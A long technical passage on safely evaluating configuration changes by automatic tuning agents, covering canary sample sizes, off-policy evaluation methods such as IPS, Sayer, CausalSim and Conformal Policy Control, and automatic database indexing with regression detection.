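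A canary needs a control group that keeps the baseline settings over the same period. Comparing the canary with the previous hour could confuse the effect of the change with that of, say, the evening rush. Microsoft's *Safe Velocity* (2020) notes that releasing a change in phases does not by itself show that the change caused a difference in quality, and recommends assigning users at random. Netflix also keeps each user in the same group throughout the test, so that nobody gets a mix of the two versions.

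### How many requests a canary needs

A canary that is too small will miss real regressions. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, gives a rough formula for the size of each group:

n ≈ 16 · p(1 − p) / δ²

Here p is the average of the two error rates and δ is the difference between them. With n requests in each group, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number 16 applies only to those two percentages.

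Detecting a rise in errors from 1% to 2% takes about 2,400 requests per group, since p is 0.015 and δ is 0.01. If the latency objective is a p99 of 500 ms, detecting a doubling of requests slower than 500 ms takes the same number, because that is also a rise from 1% to 2%. Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 in 100,000 takes about 2.4 million requests per group.

For a service with 2,000 requests a minute, a canary on 1% of traffic receives 20 a minute. With a control group of the same size, detecting the rise from 1% to 2% would take two hours, and detecting the rarer problem would take 83 days. In both cases, the candidate would cause about 24 extra failures by the time the canary reached the required size. Using all remaining traffic as the control roughly halves both detection times, because the baseline's error rate is then known almost exactly.

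Large regressions show up much faster. Detecting a rise from 1% to 10% takes only about 100 requests per group, which helps explain Netflix's results. In tests with deliberately corrupted data and about 0.2% of global traffic, the canary detected the fault in two and a half to four minutes, when it was producing ten times as many errors as the control. We can infer little from those times about how quickly the canary would detect a slight regression, and sysdesign-wiki notes that Netflix has published no false-alarm or missed-fault rates for normal operation.

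Lehr's formula also assumes that requests fail independently and that someone checks the result once, at the end. Failures often come in bursts, which requires a larger sample. Checking every minute and stopping at the first apparent difference raises the false-alarm rate far above 5%, so continuous monitoring needs sequential tests, which allow for repeated checks. Watching many measures also increases the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent measures and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, a harmless candidate has a 64% chance of failing at least one.

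These numbers are a problem for an agent that learns quickly. Even with 2,000 requests split evenly between the candidate and the baseline, a one-minute trial like AdaptR4j's would provide less than half the sample needed to detect a doubling of a 1% error rate.

### Canary checks at Google and Meta

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes an automatic system that evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day at Google. The system compares the canary with a control, using at least five minutes of data, and returns a pass or a fail. If any check fails, the whole change fails. Davidovič and Beyer recommend using a few measures that clearly indicate health, and report that adding weakly relevant ones gave poor results.

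Google's system also learned which differences were normal for each program, so when an engineer kept resubmitting a failed change, it gradually came to treat the bad behavior as normal and stopped flagging it. Davidovič and Beyer expected this to matter less as engineers learned to investigate failures. An agent that automatically proposes the same setting again would bring the problem back, unless the operator limits its attempts or excludes them from what the system learns.

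*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the Service Health Checker, which examines every code and configuration change as it spreads from a few machines to the whole company. Most pipelines undo the change automatically if a check fails. Engineers who write checks can skip the smallest canaries, where there is too little data to reach a conclusion. They can also try a new threshold on 30 days of past measurements before using it.

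False alarms were the main operating problem because engineers learned to ignore checks that often failed for no reason. Over one year, better default checks, better-matched control groups and feedback to the owners of poor checks reduced the false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers reviewed 500 failures and found that the reported rate was only about 0.5% too low. KL and colleagues do not report how often the checks missed regressions, so part of the result remains uncertain. They note that a check could avoid all false alarms by being too loose to ever fail, but it would then miss every regression.

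Designers must also decide what to do when a candidate receives no traffic during its canary trial. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026), a canary design for robots and similar agents, moves such a candidate on to full deployment. That avoids blocking a rarely used function, but the function's first real use then happens after the canary has ended. For a tuning agent, extending the trial or returning to the baseline would be safer.

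A canary can still miss the retry problem. With 1% of traffic on the three-attempt policy, the dependency receives about 1,004 calls a second instead of 1,000. The canary's users see far fewer failures, so the candidate passes. If the dependency can handle 1,200 calls, the overload begins only when the policy reaches about half of all traffic. Both groups call the same dependency, so the overload affects the control group too, and the comparison may still favor the candidate. Meta's checker partly covers this case by also running the checks for a service's critical dependencies. A fixed limit on the dependency's own error rate would catch the overload even when both groups look equally bad.

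## Judging a new policy from old logs: machine repair, load balancing and caching

The old policy's logs can sometimes show what reward the candidate's choices would have earned, which a shadow run cannot. If the old policy occasionally made the choice that the candidate would make, its records show how that choice turned out. This is off-policy evaluation, a form of counterfactual evaluation that estimates one policy's performance from the records of another.

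Cloud systems constantly produce suitable records, as Lecuyer, Lockerman and colleagues pointed out in *Harvesting Randomness to Optimize Distributed Systems* (2017). A load balancer may send each request to a random server, and a cache may pick at random which items to consider deleting. The researchers proposed using logs of these choices to test new policies without deploying them, and tried this on three systems. It worked for machine repair in Microsoft's Azure cloud, but much less well for load balancing and caching.

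### Inverse propensity scoring

Each record must include the situation, the action, the reward, and the action's propensity, which is the probability that the old policy would choose that action in that situation.

Suppose a log covers 1,000 machines that stopped responding. The old policy waited ten minutes before rebooting with probability 0.9 and three minutes with probability 0.1. Downtime averaged 9 minutes in the 900 cases with a long wait and 7 minutes in the 100 cases with a short one. A candidate would choose each wait half the time. The log contains too many long waits and too few short ones to represent it, so the analyst multiplies each record by the candidate's probability divided by the old policy's:

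(900 × 9 × 0.5/0.9 + 100 × 7 × 0.5/0.1) / 1,000 = 8 minutes.

This method is inverse propensity scoring (IPS). For N records, with π for the candidate's probabilities and p for the old policy's, the general formula is

estimated reward = (1/N) × Σ rᵢ × π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / p(aᵢ | xᵢ),

where xᵢ is the situation in record i, aᵢ the action and rᵢ the reward. The estimate is right on average because the old policy's probability cancels. In situation x, action a turns up in the log with probability p(a | x), and its weight is π(a | x) / p(a | x). It therefore contributes π(a | x) times its reward, exactly as it would if the candidate were running.

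In the example, averaging the two groups separately would have given the same answer. The weights matter when the old policy's choice depended on the situation. If the policy gave short waits mainly to machines that rarely recover, a plain average would make short waits look worse than they are. Dividing each record by the probability that the old policy would choose that wait for that machine removes the distortion.

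One log can be used to evaluate many candidate policies, since each record provides information about every policy that might have made the same choice. A live comparison has to divide the traffic among the candidates. According to Lecuyer and colleagues' error formulas, comparing 1,000 candidates live takes roughly 100 times as much data as evaluating them from a log in which ten actions were equally likely to be chosen.

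### What the log has to contain

IPS requires the old policy's probabilities. Lecuyer and colleagues suggest reading them from the program's code or estimating them from the log. It is safer to save them when the policy makes each decision. The service described in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016) records each decision immediately and adds the reward later, so the record shows the situation as it was when the policy acted.

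Many systems follow fixed rules, so they have no useful probabilities to record. *Beyond IPS* (2026) addresses this problem in advertising, where a company may have many candidates and only a few slots for live tests. It mainly aims to rank the candidates well enough to choose which ones to test. It still assumes that the same advertisement shown in the same situation would earn the same reward under either policy.

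The old policy must also have some chance of taking every action that the candidate might take, a condition called overlap. A service that always makes three attempts per call does not meet this condition. Operators can create overlap by adding some randomness in advance, and *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) treats the choice of those probabilities as a design problem. But this randomness is itself exploration, so some users experience the unusual actions.

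Finally, one action must not change the situation or reward for later actions. Statisticians call such effects interference. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* warns of interference in feeds that show several items at once and on social platforms, where one user's experience affects another's. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), an advertising system randomly varied the threshold that decides which advertisements appear prominently. Estimates from its logs closely matched the results of a live group whose thresholds were about 18% lower. This early success depended on explicitly excluding any reaction by users or advertisers, and over a longer period advertisers might have changed their bids.

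### An action logged 1% of the time

Even if all three conditions hold, the estimate can be too noisy to use. Suppose the old policy takes an action 1% of the time and the candidate would always take it. Each matching record then has a weight of 100, and all the others have a weight of zero.

For example, if the action always earns a reward of 1 and 10,000 records contain the expected 100 matches, the estimate is 1, which is correct. But the number of matches varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 10. With 110 matches the estimate is 1.1, and with 90 it is 0.9. An error of 10% is therefore typical, even though the rewards don't vary.

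For an action with a fixed reward c and propensity p, the variance per record is c² × (1 − p)/p. This is 99c² at a propensity of 1% and c² at 50%, so an action with a 1% propensity needs 99 times as many records as one with a 50% propensity for the same precision.

Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, reduced this noise with the help of a model that predicts rewards. For each record, their estimator starts with the model's prediction for the candidate's action. If the old policy took that action, the estimator adds a correction:

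prediction + (actual reward − prediction) / propensity.

If the model predicts 0.9 in the example, only the remaining 0.1 gets the weight of 100. With 110 matches, the estimate is 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.1 = 1.01, so the typical error falls from 10% to 1%.

The doubly robust method gets its name because its estimate is correct on average if either the model or the propensities are accurate. If both are slightly wrong, the bias is the average product of the two errors, which is usually small. Dudík and colleagues tested the method on nine classification datasets with known answers, hiding all but one randomly chosen outcome for each example. Predictions from the model alone had a large bias. IPS and the doubly robust method did not, and the doubly robust method had a smaller overall error than IPS.

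### How long to wait for a broken machine

In the Azure case, a controller decides how long to wait for an unresponsive machine before rebooting it. Waiting may avoid a reboot, which takes about ten minutes, but it wastes time if the machine never recovers. The goal is to minimize the downtime multiplied by the number of customers' virtual machines affected.

When Lecuyer and colleagues collected their data, Azure always waited ten minutes for a machine to recover before rebooting it. This cautious default happened to reveal how much downtime any shorter wait would have caused. If a machine recovered after four minutes, a three-minute limit would have caused 13 minutes of downtime (three of waiting and ten of rebooting), and a five-minute limit would have caused four.

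They could therefore check the method against known answers. They simulated an ordinary log by picking a random wait for each failure and hiding the outcomes of the other waits, then used IPS to evaluate a new policy. With 3,500 records, the median error was 8%, and the error was within about 20% in 95% of simulations. That was accurate enough to conclude that the new policy was better than the default. With 10,000 simulated records, they could also train a policy whose reward was within 15% of the reward of a policy trained on the full outcomes. Azure's team decided to put such policies into production.

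Machine repair suits IPS unusually well because there are few actions, the result is known within minutes, and rebooting one machine hardly affects how long another takes to recover. The randomness was simulated, so the test gives little evidence of whether an ordinary production log would have contained enough randomness.

That became a problem once Azure used shorter waits. If the controller reboots a machine after three minutes, the new log can't show whether it would have recovered after four. *Sayer* (Lécuyer, Kim and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found that estimates of a candidate policy's cost were off by 9% when they were based on data from a later, better-tuned Azure policy. Collecting more data of the same kind did not reduce the error.

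Their method, Sayer, waits the full ten minutes in a random share of cases, 10% in the main tests. It also uses everything that each wait reveals. Suppose the policy waits three minutes in 90% of cases and ten in the rest, and the candidate would wait five. Ordinary IPS has no matching records at all. Sayer weights each record by the probability that the log would reveal the candidate's outcome, whichever wait the policy chose:

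- If the machine recovers within three minutes, both waits reveal the outcome, so the record gets a weight of 1.
- Otherwise only the ten-minute wait reveals it, so those records get a weight of 10.

Lécuyer and colleagues tested Sayer on about 13,500 real failures, spanning a hardware change and a major software upgrade. They let each method collect its own partial data before the upgrade, retrained its policy on that data, and measured the downtime afterwards.

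| Method | Reduction in downtime compared with always waiting ten minutes |
|---|---|
| Retraining with complete information | 15.5% |
| Sayer | 14.7% |
| Training once, on older complete data | 8.6% |
| Retraining with ordinary IPS | 8.5% |
| Retraining with a reward model alone | 7.6% |

Three methods that estimated the missing outcomes without proper weights also ranked Sayer's policy and its competitors in the wrong order, so an operator relying on them might have deployed a worse policy.

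Exploration reduced Sayer's improvement only slightly in this case, from 26.5% to 25% in an earlier period. The trial action was the old default, a ten-minute wait, which Azure already considered safe. The team was already using it for 35% of its decisions to collect data. Most tuning problems don't have a safe action that reveals the results of all the others.

Sayer also did well at deciding how many spare virtual machines to create when a customer asks for a group of them. Ordering more machines might have slowed the delivery of the first ones, which would have made the logged outcomes misleading. Lécuyer and colleagues tested for this by sending 1,000 requests of random size and found no significant effect. Other operators could run a similar test before relying on their logs. However, Lécuyer and colleagues say that Sayer doesn't apply to policies that keep long-term state or whose decisions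 interact in complex ways.

### Sending every request to the faster server

Load balancing is one of those cases. Lecuyer and colleagues set up two servers behind Nginx, a web server that can also distribute requests. Each server slowed down as it had more open connections, and the second had a fixed extra delay. They logged a policy that chose between the servers at random, used IPS to estimate the average latency of other policies, and then ran each policy to measure its actual average latency.

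| Policy | Estimate from the log | Measured when running |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 s | 0.44 s |
| Server with the fewest open connections | 0.36 s | 0.38 s |
| Always the first server | 0.31 s | 0.70 s |
| Policy learned from the log | 0.32 s | 0.35 s |

The policy with the best estimate was by far the worst in practice. In the log, the first server was fast partly because the other server was handling half the requests.

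A simple queueing model shows how the error arises. Suppose two servers receive a total of 120 requests a second, and the first can handle 110 a second and the second 90. Requests arrive at random and take random times to process, so the average time a request spends at a server is 1 / (capacity − arrivals). With an even split, each server receives 60 requests a second, so the average time is 1/50 of a second (20 ms) at the first and 1/30 of a second (33.3 ms) at the second.

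IPS takes these two averages and combines them in whatever proportion the candidate would use. The true averages change with the proportion.

| Share sent to the first server | Estimate from the log | True average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26.7 ms | 26.7 ms |
| 58% | 25.6 ms | 25.0 ms |
| 75% | 23.3 ms | 41.7 ms |
| 100% | 20.0 ms | grows without limit |

In the last row, the first server receives ten more requests a second than it can handle. After one minute, 600 requests are waiting and a new one takes more than five seconds. The estimate is quite good for a policy close to the old one but becomes useless as the candidate policy differs more from it.

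More records would only make the 20 ms figure more precise. The doubly robust method doesn't help either, because a model fitted to this log would also predict 20 ms for the first server, and the logged rewards would show no error to correct. Even if the log recorded the queue length with each decision, it would contain very little about the long queues that the candidate would cause, because with an even split the first server has ten or more requests only about 0.2% of the time.

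Lecuyer and colleagues considered weighting whole sequences of decisions instead of single ones, but the weights quickly become enormous. A random policy sends 20 requests in a row to the first of two servers about once in a million sequences, so that sequence would need a weight of about a million. They also suggested randomizing each server's share of traffic for a longer block of requests. In the example, giving the first server 80% for several minutes would raise its average from 20 ms to about 71 ms and reveal the danger. But this is a trial on real users, and it needs its own limit on the share, because a block at 100% would leave a backlog.

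The policy learned from the log beat the standard rule of choosing the server with the fewest connections. It used the log to predict each server's latency at its current load, then sent each request to the faster one. When one server filled up, the policy switched to the other, so it never strayed far from the conditions the log covered.

### Keeping the wrong items in a cache

A cache holds copies of frequently used items in fast memory, and when it is full, it must delete something to make room. Lecuyer and colleagues used Redis, an in-memory store that chooses which item to delete from a random sample. They defined the reward for each deletion as the time until a client next requested the deleted item, so a longer time meant a better deletion.

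Their test had a few large items and many small ones. Clients requested each large item twice as often as each small one, but it took up four times the space, so four small items in its place would have served twice as many requests. The learned policy kept the large items because clients would soon request them again. With this policy, 48.7% of requested items were in the cache, compared with 48.5% when items were deleted at random. A hand-written rule that divided each item's request rate by its size reached 58.9%.

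More accurate estimates of this reward would not have helped, because the reward ignored the space that a deletion frees for other items. If clients make the same requests regardless of what is in the cache, an engineer can test a caching rule more simply by replaying the recorded requests through a simulated cache and counting how many it could answer. The servers' recorded latencies can't be replayed this way, because they depend on the policy that was running.

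### CausalSim: correcting a replay for the old policy's influence

Engineers often test a new algorithm by replaying a trace, a recording of the conditions that an earlier algorithm met. This is valid only if the new algorithm would have met the same conditions. *CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) shows how this assumption fails for video streaming. A video player downloads a film in short pieces and picks the quality, and so the size, of each one. The recorded download speed depends on the size of the piece as well as the network, because a connection takes time to reach full speed and a small piece may finish downloading before then. Replaying speeds recorded from small pieces therefore underestimates how fast large ones would have downloaded.

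CausalSim tries to separate the two influences using data from an experiment that assigned algorithms to users at random. Suppose small pieces download at 4 megabits a second on average and large ones at 6. Random assignment means both groups had similar networks, so the difference must come from the size of the pieces. If size multiplies the speed by a fixed factor, large pieces download 1.5 times as fast. A user who recorded 2 megabits a second with small pieces would have had about 3 with large ones on the same network.

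The full method replaces this multiplication with three neural networks. The first estimates the hidden network conditions from the action and the measured speed. The second is trained to identify which algorithm was running from that estimate alone. Training adjusts the first until the second is no more accurate than chance, because the true network conditions should have the same distribution under every algorithm. The third predicts what would happen if a different algorithm ran under those conditions.

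Alomar and colleagues tested CausalSim on more than 230,000 sessions from Puffer, a research streaming service that compares algorithms on real viewers. They left out one algorithm at a time and predicted its stall rate, the share of time viewers spend waiting for the video to load. CausalSim's errors ranged from 2% to 28%, compared with 49% to 68% for an ordinary replay. However, CausalSim ranked two similar algorithms in the wrong order.

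They also used CausalSim to tune an existing algorithm, testing over 150 variants in two days, and then deployed one of them on Puffer. The ordinary replay predicted that this variant would stall 34% more than a standard competitor. CausalSim predicted that the competitor would stall 58% more than the variant, and in the live test the competitor stalled 43% more. This is good evidence that the correction can reverse a wrong conclusion, but it comes from a single deployment, and the networks and viewers had changed since the original data was collected.

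Alomar and colleagues then simulated load balancing over eight servers of different speeds. CausalSim had to estimate how long a job recorded on one server would have taken on another, without knowing the job's size or the servers' speeds. Its median error for total latency was 27%, compared with 468% for a neural network trained directly on the logs. The researchers supplied the rules for how queues build up, which IPS lacked in the two-server example. In that example, each request takes the first server about 9.1 ms, so 120 requests per second would give it 1.09 seconds of work every second, and a simulator that tracks the queue will predict the overload.

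The method needs random assignment among several sufficiently different policies, and the load-balancing test used data from 16 policies. It also assumes that the hidden conditions don't depend on the new policy. Alomar and colleagues give network routing as a case where this assumption fails, because a new route has different conditions. The simulated jobs arrived regardless of how slow the servers were, but on a live system, retries would add to any overload.

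### Conformal Policy Control: limiting the departure from a safe policy

In the two-server table, the estimate became worse as the candidate moved further from the logged policy. Conformal Policy Control, which Prinster and colleagues published in March 2026, uses the probability ratio from IPS to limit that distance. The operator supplies a safe policy, records of its results, an optimised but untested policy, and α, the highest acceptable average loss. If the loss is 1 for each breach of a latency limit and 0 otherwise, for example, α is the highest acceptable breach rate.

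The method caps the new policy's probability for each action at β times the safe policy's, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 100%:

π_β(a | x) ∝ min( π_new(a | x), β × π_safe(a | x) ).

The table shows the result for a choice among three settings.

| Setting | Safe policy | New policy | Deployed at β = 1 | Deployed at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 50% | 22% |
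| B | 9% | 30% | 45% | 67% |
| C | 1% | 60% | 5% | 11% |

A very small β gives back the safe policy, and a very large one gives the new policy. Prinster and colleagues choose β as follows:

1. Start with a β so small that the result is the safe policy.
2. Weight each recorded loss by the capped policy's probability for that action divided by the safe policy's, as in IPS.
3. Add one imaginary record with the worst possible loss and the largest possible weight.
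4. If the weighted average loss is at most α, try a slightly larger β.
5. At the first failure, stop and deploy the last β that passed.

Step 3 makes the method cautious when data are scarce. Suppose α is 1% and the safe policy's records contain no breaches. The safe policy itself needs 99 records to pass the test, because the imaginary breach must make up no more than 1% of the total weight. At β = 5, setting C has a weight of about 11, so passing takes about 1,100 records.

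A simpler approach would be to estimate the risk of every candidate and deploy the boldest one that looks safe. This tends to select a candidate whose risk the estimate happens to understate. The theorem behind Conformal Policy Control takes the selection into account. It guarantees that the average loss of the deployed policy is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen β would change, in relative terms, if one record were replaced. The second term can matter when the tolerance is tight. With α at 1%, B at 1 and ε at 0.01, the guaranteed limit is about 2%.

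The guarantee holds on average over situations and possible sets of records, so a particular deployment or action may still be unsafe. It also requires that the safe policy has an average loss of at most α, that the mix of situations stays the same, and that the safe policy gives every action some probability. If the safe policy is a fixed default, the cap on every other setting is zero and the agent never leaves the default. The exact weights take too much computation after several rounds of updates, so the working version approximates them, and the theorem doesn't strictly cover that version.

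The experiments suggest that the approximation works reasonably well. In one set, a learner chose which data points to collect from three datasets, and some choices were forbidden. The method kept the share of forbidden choices at the 20% target while the learner's predictions improved. In another, a small language model proposed sequences in a synthetic test that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without control, the share of invalid proposals soon rose above 80%. With tolerances somewhat above 60%, the method kept that share within the limit and gave slightly better results than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. In a further test with a tolerance of 40%, violations stayed well below the limit.

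None of these experiments involved a live system, and their tolerances are far looser than a typical SLO. An invalid sequence wastes only one test, so a 60% failure rate is tolerable.

This method would also fail under interference. In the two-server example, the safe policy sends half the requests to the first server, so a new policy that sends every request there only doubles the probability of choosing it, which a β of 2 allows. The records contain almost no requests slower than 500 ms, so the new policy would pass the test. A plain limit of 100 requests a second on the first server would prevent the overload, but the operator would have to know the server's capacity to set it.

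## Automatic indexes in Azure SQL Database: estimates, test copies and reversals

Logs can't show the result of a change that nobody has tried, but a database can estimate it with its built-in model of how much work queries take. Index tuners typically use these estimates to choose indexes. Azure SQL Database, Microsoft's cloud database service, can create indexes automatically. It builds the chosen index on the live database, monitors users' queries, and removes the index if they get slower.

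### How an index can slow a query

A query is a request to a database for particular rows, such as all the orders from one customer. Without an index, the database may have to read the whole table of orders. An index is a sorted copy of one or more columns in which each entry points to its row, so the database can go straight to that customer's orders.

The database can usually answer a query in many ways. Its query optimizer compares some of them and picks the one with the lowest estimated cost. This is the query plan, a sequence of steps such as "find this customer's orders in the index, then look up the product for each". The cost estimates depend heavily on how many rows the optimizer predicts for each step.

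A new index can slow a database by adding work to writes, since each row added to the table also needs an entry in the index. In one workload in *Automatic Indexing in Oracle* (Chakkappen, Kunjibettu and colleagues, 2025), new indexes roughly doubled the processor time of one write statement, from 76 to 155 seconds. An index also gives the optimizer more plans to choose from, and if its estimates are wrong, the optimizer may replace a good plan with a slower one.

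### One recommendation, from estimate to reversal

Suppose a shop's database often searches its orders by delivery date and has no index on that column. A recommendation to add one would go through five steps:

1. **Estimate.** The tuning software describes a hypothetical index to the optimizer, which plans the query as if the index existed and returns an estimated cost. Engineers call this a "what-if" estimate. The database neither builds the index nor runs the new plan.
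2. **Size limits.** The service makes no recommendation for tables larger than 10 GB, or if the index would probably fill more than 90% of the space allowed for the database.
3. **Creation.** The service waits for a quiet period and builds the index. Once it has started, it doesn't pause or cancel the work, even if traffic unexpectedly rises.
4. **Comparison.** The service checks whether queries have become faster. *Automatic Index Management in Azure SQL Database* (2018) describes a comparison of each query's processor time before and after the change.
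5. **Decision.** The service keeps the index if performance has clearly improved. Otherwise it removes it.

According to Microsoft's current documentation, the comparison lasts between 30 minutes and 72 hours, and takes longer for queries that run less often. If the service detects a regression during that period, it reverses the change immediately.

Automatic index creation is off by default in Azure SQL Database but on by default in a related product, SQL database in Microsoft Fabric. An administrator who accepts a recommendation in Azure's web portal gets the comparison and reversal, but one who runs the equivalent SQL command directly does not. An AI agent that worked by writing SQL commands would lose the same protection.

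*Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database* (Das, Grbic and colleagues, 2019) reports that the service had been generally available for more than two years and had significantly improved the performance of hundreds of thousands of databases. *Understanding and Detecting Query Performance Regression in Practical Index Tuning* (Wu, Dutt and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2019 paper as finding that the service had to remove about 11% of the indexes it created because queries had regressed.

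About one in nine of these software-recommended changes made a live database worse. That figure is about seven years old, so the current rate may be different, and it covers only the regressions that the service detected.

### Testing an index on a copy of the database

Das and colleagues also experimented at scale with production databases, and say that this gave them confidence in their recommendations for complex real applications. The traditional way to run such experiments without slowing anyone's queries is to use a test copy. The procedure resembles a shadow run, except that the candidate needs its own copy of the data:

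1. Make two copies of the live database as it stands at one moment.
2. Build the candidate index on one copy and leave the other unchanged as a control.
3. Record the statements that users send to the live database and replay them on both copies.
4. Compare processor use, throughput and the time each query takes.

*AIM* (Yadav, Valluri and Zaït, 2023) describes Meta's index manager, which builds candidate indexes on a copy of the database and checks that the optimizer uses them efficiently before building the best ones on the live database. To compare AIM with human experts, Yadav and colleagues removed all the secondary indexes (those other than the table's primary one) from a test machine and let AIM build a new set. A control machine with the same hardware, data and workload kept the indexes that administrators had chosen. AIM reached comparable performance, in most cases with fewer indexes.

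AIM's definition of a successful change includes a limit for each query:

cost after the change ≤ (1 + λ) × cost before it.

With λ at 0.1, no query's cost may rise by more than 10%, however much the others improve. This is stricter than the conservative bandit rule described earlier, which compares only totals with the baseline.

A copy stops matching the original at the next write unless the operator applies every later change to the copy too, in an order that gives the same result. If a replay sends a customer's order before the statement that creates the customer's account, the copy rejects the order, and later updates to that order have no effect. As such differences accumulate, the copy's tables contain different numbers of rows from the live ones, and the optimizer may begin to choose different plans. A longer test includes more of the rare queries but gives these differences more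 time to build up.

Chakkappen and colleagues report that test copies of large databases can be extremely expensive to store and keep synchronized. Capturing and replaying the full workload is also difficult, so engineers typically replay only a core set of queries. If they leave out the writes, the test misses much of the overhead an index adds.

For example, suppose an index saves half a second of processor time on a query that runs 1,000 times a day, or 500 seconds a day. The same table receives 5 million new rows a day, and updating the index takes an extra 0.2 milliseconds for each, or 1,000 seconds a day. A replay without writes would show a saving of 500 seconds a day, even though the index increases the live database's processor time by 500 seconds a day.

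### Testing hidden indexes on the live database

Oracle tests indexes on the live database rather than on a copy, and hides them from users' queries during the test. The software first describes a candidate index using estimated statistics, without building it. If the optimizer would use the index, the software builds it but keeps it invisible, then reruns past queries in the background with the index available. To protect users, the software limits the test's processor and disk use and stops any rerun that takes much longer than the query's past average. Users' queries can use the index only if the test shows a large enough improvement.

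Oracle's tests also give some evidence about the accuracy of planning with hypothetical indexes. For one workload, Chakkappen and colleagues compared the optimizer's plans before and after the software built the indexes and collected real statistics. The optimizer chose the same plan for 54,504 of 62,723 statements (about 87%) and a different plan for the rest. Oracle also runs the queries, because matching plans don't show that the cost estimates were right.

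Oracle measures an index's benefit directly but only estimates the processor time it adds to writes, because rerunning writes could interfere with users' work. For the estimate, Oracle measures the processor time needed to build the index, divides it by the number of rows, and multiplies by the number of daily changes and an adjustment factor.

Even an invisible index can slow the live system, because the database has to update it with every write. In one workload, Oracle's software built 24 indexes that never became visible but seemed to cause a regression during the day they were in place. The software now makes a rough check before building an index. It assumes the index would eliminate the work of reading data for a query, and doesn't build it if updating it would take more work than that saves.

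### Total time fell by 47%, but 46 queries regressed

Wu, Dutt and colleagues measured how often index recommendations slow queries down, using Microsoft's SQL Server 2022 and its standard index tuner. They tested 724 queries from four public benchmarks and ten real customer workloads. In their "one-shot" tests, the tuner recommended all the indexes it estimated would help a single query. The researchers built those indexes and timed the query before and after, counting a regression if the query took at least 50% longer.

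By that definition, 46 queries (6.4%) regressed, while total execution time fell from 5.44 to 2.88 hours. Results varied widely between workloads. The table shows five of the fourteen; those with names beginning with "Real" are customer workloads.

| Workload | Queries | Regressions | Time before | Time after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-ED | 36 | 0 | 2.43 h | 0.29 h | −88% |
| JOB | 108 | 14 | 0.33 h | 0.22 h | −33% |
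| STATS | 91 | 3 | 0.23 h | 0.24 h | +6% |
| Real-DY | 29 | 4 | 0.58 h | 0.62 h | +6% |
| Real-RE | 21 | 4 | 0.23 h | 0.27 h | +17% |
| All fourteen | 724 | 46 | 5.44 h | 2.88 h | −47% |

Real-ED accounts for more than four-fifths of the time saved. Without it, total time for the other workloads falls by only 14%. Three workloads became slower overall, and their owners would gain nothing from the improvement in someone else's database. The totals also count each query once, but on a live system a regression in a query that runs every second matters much more than one in a weekly report.

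A service that tunes a live database often adds indexes gradually, to avoid interrupting users. Wu, Dutt and colleagues simulated this by letting the tuner add one index at a time until it had no more to recommend. Of the 988 steps, 101 (10.2%) caused a regression. The query times before each step added up to 11.12 hours, and those after added up to 15.10 hours, an increase of 36%. One workload, Real-DY, caused the increase, and the total for the others fell by about a quarter. One-shot tests may therefore make gradual tuning look safer than it is.

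### Why a wrong row count leads to a slow plan

Most of the serious regressions involved a nested-loop join. A join combines rows from two tables, such as orders and the products they contain. A nested-loop join takes each order in turn and looks up its products. A hash join reads each table once and matches the rows through a temporary lookup table in memory.

Suppose a hash join takes about one second, mostly spent reading the product table, and an index on that table would let the database look up a product in 0.1 ms. The optimizer predicts that 100 orders will match the user's search, but 100,000 do.

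| Matching orders | Nested-loop join with the index | Hash join |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (predicted) | 10 ms | about 1,000 ms |
| 10,000 | 1,000 ms | about 1,000 ms |
| 100,000 (actual) | 10,000 ms | about 1,000 ms |

The optimizer chooses the nested-loop join because its estimate is 100 times lower, but the query takes ten times as long as before. The same wrong prediction did no harm before the index existed. Each lookup would have required reading the whole product table, so the optimizer predicted that the nested-loop join would be slow even for 100 orders and chose the hash join.

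In one customer workload, the optimizer predicted about 53,000 rows, but there were 4.4 million. The what-if estimate for the affected part of the plan fell by 8%, but that part's actual running time rose from 1.9 to 5.4 seconds.

Along with indexes, the tuner recommends new statistics, which are summaries of the data that the optimizer uses to predict row counts. In that case, when Wu, Dutt and colleagues added only the new statistics, the query became even slower than it was with the indexes. The tuner rated the indexes as an improvement because it compared them with a plan that the new statistics had already made worse. An operator who removed the indexes but kept the statistics could leave the query slower than it was originally.

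Wu, Dutt and colleagues traced 28 significant regressions from the one-shot and gradual tests to specific plan changes, and new nested-loop joins accounted for 23 of the regressions. When they created the same indexes in PostgreSQL, such joins appeared in 60% to 100% of regressions in most cases, so the problem is not specific to Microsoft's optimizer.

### Predicting a regression before building the index

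A database that has already run a query knows how many rows each step produced. Wu, Dutt and colleagues' detector uses those counts to correct the what-if estimate:

1. It compares the old plan with the proposed one and looks for a new nested-loop join that reads directly from a table. The join must account for more than 10% of the plan's estimated cost, and the detector ignores the fastest tenth of the workload's queries.
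2. For each of the join's two inputs, it finds the matching step in the old plan and divides the actual row count by the predicted one. If the result is below 1, it uses 1.
3. It multiplies the estimated cost of the repeated lookups, and of the join itself, by both ratios.
4. It corrects the equivalent join in the old plan too, if it finds one. If the new plan now costs more than the old, it predicts a regression.

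In the example, the ratio for orders is 100,000 / 100 = 1,000, and the ratio for products is 1. The estimate for the nested-loop join rises from 10 ms to 10,000 ms. The estimate for the hash join rises much less because that join still reads each table only once. The detector predicts a regression, and the operator can reject the index without building it.

Wu, Dutt and colleagues measured how much execution time a database would save by following the detector. On the JOB benchmark, building every recommended index reduced execution time by 33%. Following the detector reduced it by 53%, and a perfect detector would have reduced it by 59%. In the gradual test on Real-RE, the corresponding figures were 14.3%, 41.5% and 41.8%. The detector thus achieved about three-quarters of the possible extra saving on JOB and almost all of it on Real-RE.

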